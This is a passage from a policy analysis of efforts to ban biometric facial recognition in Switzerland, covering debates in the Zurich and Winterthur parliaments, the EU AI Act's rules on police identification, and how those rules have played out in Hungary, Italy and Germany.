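| National Council (lower house) | 52.7% | 25.2% | 77.9% |
| Council of States (upper house) | 55.2% | 28.7% | 83.9% |

Support ranged from 90 percent among the Greens to just over 60 percent among the Liberals and the Centre. A majority of candidates from the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), 51.5 percent, were against. In each house of parliament, about three quarters of the members standing for re-election were in favour.

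The figures come from candidates who chose to fill in a questionnaire that voters would read. The question did not mention exceptions or searches after a crime, the points on which the alliance and its more moderate critics disagree. A candidate who wanted to stop live surveillance but let the police look for a murderer in station footage could honestly have answered "rather yes". The figures are good evidence that a ban sounded attractive in 2023, but they don't reliably predict how anyone would vote on a particular text.

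On 4 March 2024, Zurich's cantonal parliament debated a motion to stop cantonal authorities from identifying people remotely in public. Wilma Willi of the Greens reminded her colleagues of their Smartvote answers and added that their names were known. The Liberals, the Centre and the SVP still opposed the motion, according to Kantonsrat Zürich's *Grundrechte und Privatsphäre im öffentlichen Raum schützen* (2024). They argued that the law already set strict limits and that a pending revision of the canton's data protection act would deal with the rest. Doris Meier of the Liberals also saw some merit in mass surveillance, because people who cause damage at demonstrations should pay for it themselves.

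### Winterthur's attempt to bind the canton

In Winterthur, the second-largest city in the canton of Zurich, members of the city parliament tried to get around the limits of municipal power through cantonal legislation. City parliaments in the canton can propose such legislation by submitting an authority initiative, and in April 2023 seven members from seven parties proposed one. Their parties ranged from the Greens and Social Democrats to the SVP and the Federal Democratic Union, a conservative Christian party. *Verbot biometrischer Gesichtserkennung* (Roth-Nater, Künzler and colleagues, 2023) lists 41 further signatories, including eight Liberals and seven members of the SVP. In total, 48 of the parliament's 60 members signed, none of them from the Green Liberals or the Alternative List.

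The text would have banned facial recognition in all publicly accessible places, with one exception. Authorities, but not private operators, could use it with a judge's approval on single, non-consecutive days, and would have to announce each use promptly in a press release. The exception would not apply at authorised demonstrations or sports events. The text falls short of the alliance's demands because it allows some identification and does not mention gait or voice.

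The city parliament sent the proposal to a committee by 38 votes to 12 in June 2023, and the committee asked for more time to see what the canton did with its data protection act. Stadtparlament Winterthur's *Antrag und Bericht zum Beschlussantrag* (2025) records that the committee returned to the proposal in August and September 2025 and rejected, by five votes to four, an amendment to protect unauthorised demonstrations as well. On 15 September the parliament adopted the original text by 44 votes to 12, with three abstentions.

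The initiative needed the support of 60 members of the cantonal parliament to proceed. Parliament debated it on 23 February 2026, the same day as a new police act, and the minutes are in Kantonsrat Zürich's *Verbot biometrischer Gesichtserkennung* (2026). The Social Democrats, the Greens and most of the Alternative List supported the initiative. They warned of false matches and of people being deterred from demonstrating, and they treated the text as a compromise worth improving. The Greens wanted to extend it to recognition by gait, eyes and voice, and to cover unauthorised demonstrations.

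Roman Schmid of the SVP cited the case of fans of the Bern football club Young Boys who attacked police officers in a stadium in Birmingham in November 2025. The police arrested two people there and six more at the airport the next day, with the help, he said, of body cameras, stadium cameras and facial recognition at the airport. The example counts against the ban on using the technology at matches, but less against the rest of the text, because a judge could have approved a search at the airport. Dieter Kläy of the Liberals objected more convincingly that a judge may take too long when the danger is immediate, and the text contained no rule for emergencies. He also disliked the limit to single days, which would prevent the police from watching a place for several days in a row. The Alternative List had instead read the same clause as permission to scan a place every second day.

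The opponents disagreed about what the law already allowed. Kläy said that the initiative would ban something that was not legal anyway, but also that it would end the pilot trials the parliament had permitted the previous autumn. Markus Schaaf of the Evangelical People's Party said that a ban would deprive the police of working tools. Schmid said that the parliament had just added a clause to the police act on identifying people by biometric features with intelligent analysis systems. If he described the clause correctly, the ban was by then far from redundant.

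The Green Liberals had backed the motion of 2024, when their speaker called a ban the only protection against biometric mass surveillance, but this time they voted no. Gabriel Mäder said that the parliament had settled the matter in the data protection and police acts and had twice turned down similar demands, and that voters had rejected a popular initiative on digital integrity in November 2025. He conceded that unjustified surveillance happens. The canton's building department had installed cameras that filmed recognisable people live and transmitted sound, until the administrative court intervened in September 2025. Mäder took this as proof that the courts work, but it also shows that an authority can go too far first and that somebody then has to sue.

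Benjamin Krähenmann of the Greens asked the Centre what kind of ban it would support, given that at least two thirds of its members had told Smartvote that they leaned towards one. Tina Deplazes replied that their answer, "rather yes", was not unconditional agreement and that security came first. Her reply was fair, and it shows that the 80 percent figure was a poor guide to whether members would support a specific text.

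The initiative got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed, and the parliament closed the matter. The broad coalition in Winterthur had not carried over to the canton. Only one member of the Evangelical People's Party, from Winterthur, supported the initiative, although the party's Daniela Roth-Nater had led the proposal in the city. The dispute has since moved to the Federal Supreme Court with the challenge to the police act. Court rulings are also putting pressure on other cantons. In St. Gallen, Schuler, Bartl and Stöckling asked their government in *Neue Rechtsprechung im Polizeirecht* whether the judgment on Lucerne's police act meant that the canton had to change its own rules on facial recognition.

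### Railway stations and the Bern demonstration

Stations are among the places where people would be most exposed to facial recognition, and neither cities nor cantons control them. The Swiss Federal Railways have around 25,000 cameras in trains and stations, according to Swissinfo. In 2023 they announced plans to track customers' movements in stations and to set shop rents by the number of visitors each shop attracts. Proctor (2023) describes this as facial recognition in *Swiss government to increase facial-recognition camera use*. However, counting visitors does not require knowing who they are, and tracking an unknown person through a station is not biometric identification unless the system compares them with stored records. Such tracking can still be intrusive, particularly if the system recognises the same person the next day.

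Winterthur's initiative cited public transport among its reasons for a ban. But Krähenmann, who supported it, admitted that the canton could not stop the railways from using facial recognition in their stations. A ban there would have to come from the federal level.

Violence at a demonstration in Bern on 11 October 2025 strengthened the case for identifying more people from pictures. It led to a question to the government in Basel and a proposal that the police employ super-recognisers. The concern is reasonable, since most people would want the police to find out who injured the officers and caused the damage.

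Super-recognisers could meet part of that demand without a database search, and none of the bans would stop them. The police in Winterthur, where the city parliament voted for a ban, have hired Switzerland's first super-recogniser. The number of faces an officer can go through in a day limits how far this kind of identification can spread. That limit disappears if a program picks out the candidates and the officer only checks them.

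## The EU AI Act and its bearing on Switzerland

Only a federal law could keep facial recognition out of Swiss railway stations, and there is no such law. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, bans some uses of facial recognition in public. The Act does not bind the Swiss police, but it is the obvious model for a Swiss law. A Swiss law copied from it would disappoint the alliance, because the Act permits the kind of search that Swiss police forces already carry out.

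### From a European initiative to a Swiss petition

In February 2021 Reclaim Your Face launched its European Citizens' Initiative, a formal procedure for asking the European Commission to propose a law. The coalition, which grew to more than 65 organisations, wanted the ban to apply to companies as well as governments, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Reclaim Your Face*.

Before the Swiss petition opened that November, AlgorithmWatch CH had little to offer people without an EU passport beyond a Twitter account to follow. Reclaim Your Face presented the petition as a complement to the European initiative and reminded dual nationals to sign both. The initiative had a much wider reach, because the Commission can propose rules for the whole EU, while a Swiss city can regulate only its own cameras.

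AlgorithmWatch CH also joined a worldwide appeal, AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies*, which Amnesty International helped to draft. The letter demands a ban on use by governments and private companies, and is more detailed than the Swiss petition. Under the ban, for example, prosecutors could not use a match as evidence. The letter also opposes systems that follow a person through a crowd without identifying them by name.

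### What the AI Act bans

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. According to Swissinfo's *Will Switzerland distance itself from the EU on mass surveillance?*, the proposal would have banned live identification in public except against serious crimes, mainly terrorism. Müller's journal article on the Act dates from this stage.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to drop the exceptions and ban all live identification in public, as the campaigners wanted. Its version would have allowed retrospective identification only for serious crimes and with a court's approval. The member states' governments wanted to keep the exceptions, and the compromise of December 2023 restored them.

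The EU adopted the compromise in 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Within days the Commission issued 135 pages of guidelines, which Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* describes as non-binding. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the bans.

Article 5 bans the police from identifying people live and at a distance in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. They may do so to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also do so to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a foreseeable terrorist attack. Finally, they may do so to find suspects in certain serious offences, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

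Each exception to the ban applies only in member states that have passed a law allowing it. There, the police need approval for each use from a judicial or independent administrative authority. In an emergency they may start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

The police may use a live system only to confirm the identity of the specific people they are looking for. This limits what they may do with the results, but even when a judge has approved the use, the system still has to scan everybody.

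The rules on retrospective identification, in Article 26(10), are much looser. The police must link each search to an offence, a threatened offence or a missing person. If they are searching for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need approval in advance or within 48 hours. But they need no approval to work out who a possible suspect is, provided they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A detective could therefore run a picture of an unknown burglar through a police database without approval, which is essentially how AFIS will be used.

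A document published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, criticises this gap and the blurred line between live and retrospective identification. AlgorithmWatch likewise asks whether "later" means a minute or a day, and complains that nobody has defined the term. This is slightly unfair, because the Act counts identification as live if it happens without significant delay, even if there is a short one. But the Act sets no limit in minutes. The police have a strong incentive to argue about the delay, since waiting long enough would free them from most of the restrictions in Article 5.

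The Act also bans anyone, including companies, from using AI to build or expand a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping, which means collecting faces in bulk from the internet or surveillance footage. Otherwise, the Act has no general ban on facial recognition by private operators. A shopping centre that wanted to identify its customers would have to comply with EU data protection law and the Act's rules for high-risk systems. These systems are legal, but their makers and users have duties such as risk management and human oversight.

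| Use | Demand | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | The alliance wants a ban | Banned, with three exceptions if national law allows them |
| Retrospective identification by police | The alliance wants a ban | Allowed with a link to an offence, a threat or a missing person; no approval needed for a first identification |
| Identification by private operators in public places | The alliance wants a ban | No general ban; data protection law and high-risk duties apply |
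| Verification, as at passport gates | The alliance would allow it | Allowed |
| Scraped face databases | The open letter wants illegitimately acquired data deleted | Untargeted scraping with AI banned |

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them, including for law enforcement. For systems like these, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 26(10) is one of these duties, so the approval rules for retrospective searches will depend on national law for another year. The amendment did not change the existing bans. It added two that are unrelated to biometric identification, on AI systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images without consent, and these have applied since 2 December 2026.

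### Hungary, Italy and Germany

Hungary threatened to use facial recognition against the people the alliance worries about most. In 2025 Viktor Orbán's government banned the Budapest Pride parade and changed the law to let the police use facial recognition even for minor offences, including taking part in a banned assembly. On 25 June, three days before the parade, AlgorithmWatch and other groups called on the Commission to intervene. They argued in AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) that live recognition at the parade would break EU law, because Article 5 has no exception for misdemeanours.

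They were clearly right about live recognition. A police force that filmed the parade and searched the footage a week later would have had a stronger legal position, because the Article 5 ban would not have applied and the duties in Article 26(10) had not yet taken effect. The difference would have mattered little to people deciding whether to march, since they would have risked the same fine either way.

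The parade went ahead with the city government's support, and thousands took part. AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* reports that the Budapest police decided not to prosecute participants, citing legal uncertainty. The organisation has since credited protests from across Europe with preventing prosecutions. The protests may have helped, but the reason the police gave suggests that the law mattered too, so the Act may have been useful even though nobody enforced it.

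The campaigners went further and demanded national bans without exceptions. They submitted a petition with 51,799 signatures to the Bundestag. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, head of policy at AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, warned that Hungary could have a snowball effect if the EU let biometric surveillance become a tool of political repression. Müller was not among the named first signatories.

Italy passed national rules, as the Act allows. Until then, its data protection authority had blocked every attempt to install facial recognition in Italian cities. The government's decree lets the police identify people live to prevent a serious and specific threat, or to find missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. It leaves out the Act's third exception, for suspects, so Italy's rules on live identification are stricter than EU law requires. The police can also add facial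 recognition to existing cameras, but may switch it on only after an offence and only to identify existing suspects.

The most controversial part of the draft concerned everyone else. Il Post's *Come funzionerebbe il riconoscimento facciale che vuole il governo* (2026) explains that, at places and events with security needs, a system could have automatically processed the biometric data of everyone who entered and kept it for seven days. In a stadium, the police could have linked faces to the names on the tickets. If somebody committed a crime during that week, investigators would have searched the stored data.

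The government argued that collecting biometric data and recognising people were separate steps, and that recognition would happen only after a crime. But the archive would have held biometric data on a whole stadium of people who were not suspected of anything. In Switzerland it would probably have met the same objection as Lucerne's storage of number plates that produced no match.

The Commission's reaction made headlines in Italy, where Euronews' *Riconoscimento facciale* (2026) summed it up as "forbidden in public spaces". That summary omits the three exceptions. The reaction may still have had an effect, since the cabinet amended the draft before approving it on 4 August 2026. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported that the new version ruled out permanent biometric archives and required the police to delete images after seven days.

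It was also unclear who would approve live searches. According to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), the police would apply to a public prosecutor, although elsewhere in Italian criminal procedure an independent judge grants such approvals. The deputy justice minister said prosecutors and judges would share the task but did not explain how. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so the government can argue that they satisfy Article 5, but prosecutors also represent one side in the trial. McConvey reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026) that Italy had started using live recognition by 1 October.

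On 10 July 2026 the Bundestag approved AI cameras at railway stations. Police in German cities had been using systems that either looked for certain patterns of behaviour or identified people by their faces. At the stations they are to have both kinds of system, according to *Einer Demokratie unwürdig*, a commentary on the vote (Schwarzbeck, 2026).

A behaviour detector might alert an officer that someone is lying on the ground or throwing a punch. It does this without identifying the person, so the Act's ban on live biometric identification does not cover it. The alliance's ban would not obviously cover it either, though the open letter might if the system singled out a person and followed them. Combining behaviour detection with face recognition is more worrying than using either alone, because software could pick somebody out for odd behaviour and then supply their name. Live police use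 of the face recognition would still have to fit one of the three exceptions.

The German government also wants to let federal police forces search the internet for faces and voices. AlgorithmWatch argues that matching a face with pictures from the internet requires a database of all those pictures, which the Act forbids anyone to build with AI. If that is technically correct, the scraping ban could block the plan, although it might not cover a search that never stored a general collection of faces. Jennissen (2026), in *KI für alle*, describes the plan as part of a wave of federal and state laws that would extend police use of AI in public places and online.

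### Who is bound in Switzerland

The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there, and to some whose systems produce results that people use there. A Zurich firm that sells face recognition software to the police in Munich has to follow it, while one that sells only to the police in Aargau generally does not. Switzerland is not a member state, so EU rules on what the police may do have no force there unless Switzerland adopts them. This holds for fedpol even when it buys from Thales, which must follow the Act for its sales in the EU.

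Adopting the Act's rules would have a limited effect in Switzerland. AFIS could continue, because the Act allows searches after an offence and requires no approval for a first identification. Live recognition would not automatically become legal, because the exceptions depend on a further national law. The alliance would mainly gain an explicit nationwide limit on live identification by the police, where today it has to rely on the absence of a legal basis and on court rulings. The risk is that parliaments would treat the three exceptions as a ready-made list of uses to permit.

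### The Federal Council's alternative

On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council decided against a Swiss AI Act. It chose to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to change Swiss law sector by sector where necessary. Only key areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection, would get general rules. Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025.

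The Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) set out three broad options for the government in its overview, *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). The government could continue with separate rules for each sector, ratify the convention, or ratify it and also follow the EU's Act. The last option would have given Swiss companies the same conditions as their EU competitors and might have made it easier to sell AI products in the EU. But according to the overview, it would also have led to very dense regulation. The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the decision and, in its *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, quoted the overview's assessment that Switzerland's technology-neutral laws are a stable foundation.

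This argument is reasonable when applied to copying a long product-safety law, but weak when applied to copying one ban. Switzerland could adopt Article 5 without imposing the paperwork for high-risk systems on manufacturers, and market access hardly matters for a rule on what the police may do. Technology-neutral law is also poorly suited to facial recognition, because the Federal Supreme Court requires an explicit basis in a formal law for automated face matching.

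Some people wanted Switzerland to align with the EU for other reasons. Ricardo Chavarriaga, who headed the Swiss office of a European association of AI laboratories, told Swissinfo in 2021 that delay would make Switzerland less competitive and weaken its protection of human rights. He compared AI systems to lifts, which nobody would buy without a safety certificate. AlgorithmWatch also pressed the Federal Council, with a broad coalition's 2024 appeal against discrimination by AI. The overview lists this appeal among the calls for clearer law.

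The convention will not by itself ban facial recognition in public spaces. It requires states to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but it does not name this one. Bär & Karrer's *No Swiss AI Act* (2025) points out that the convention is not self-executing, so it needs Swiss legislation before it has much effect. The federal overview examined only federal law, so the government chose its approach without studying the cantonal police acts, which matter most for cameras in streets and squares.

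The Federal Department of Justice and Police was supposed to have a bill ready by the end of 2026 for consultation, the stage at which cantons, parties and associations comment on a draft. On 28 October the government published an interim report instead. The consultation is now due in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*. The planned general rules are to cover matters such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. A limit on biometric identification could fit under data protection, but without a draft, the alliance has no federal text to support or oppose.
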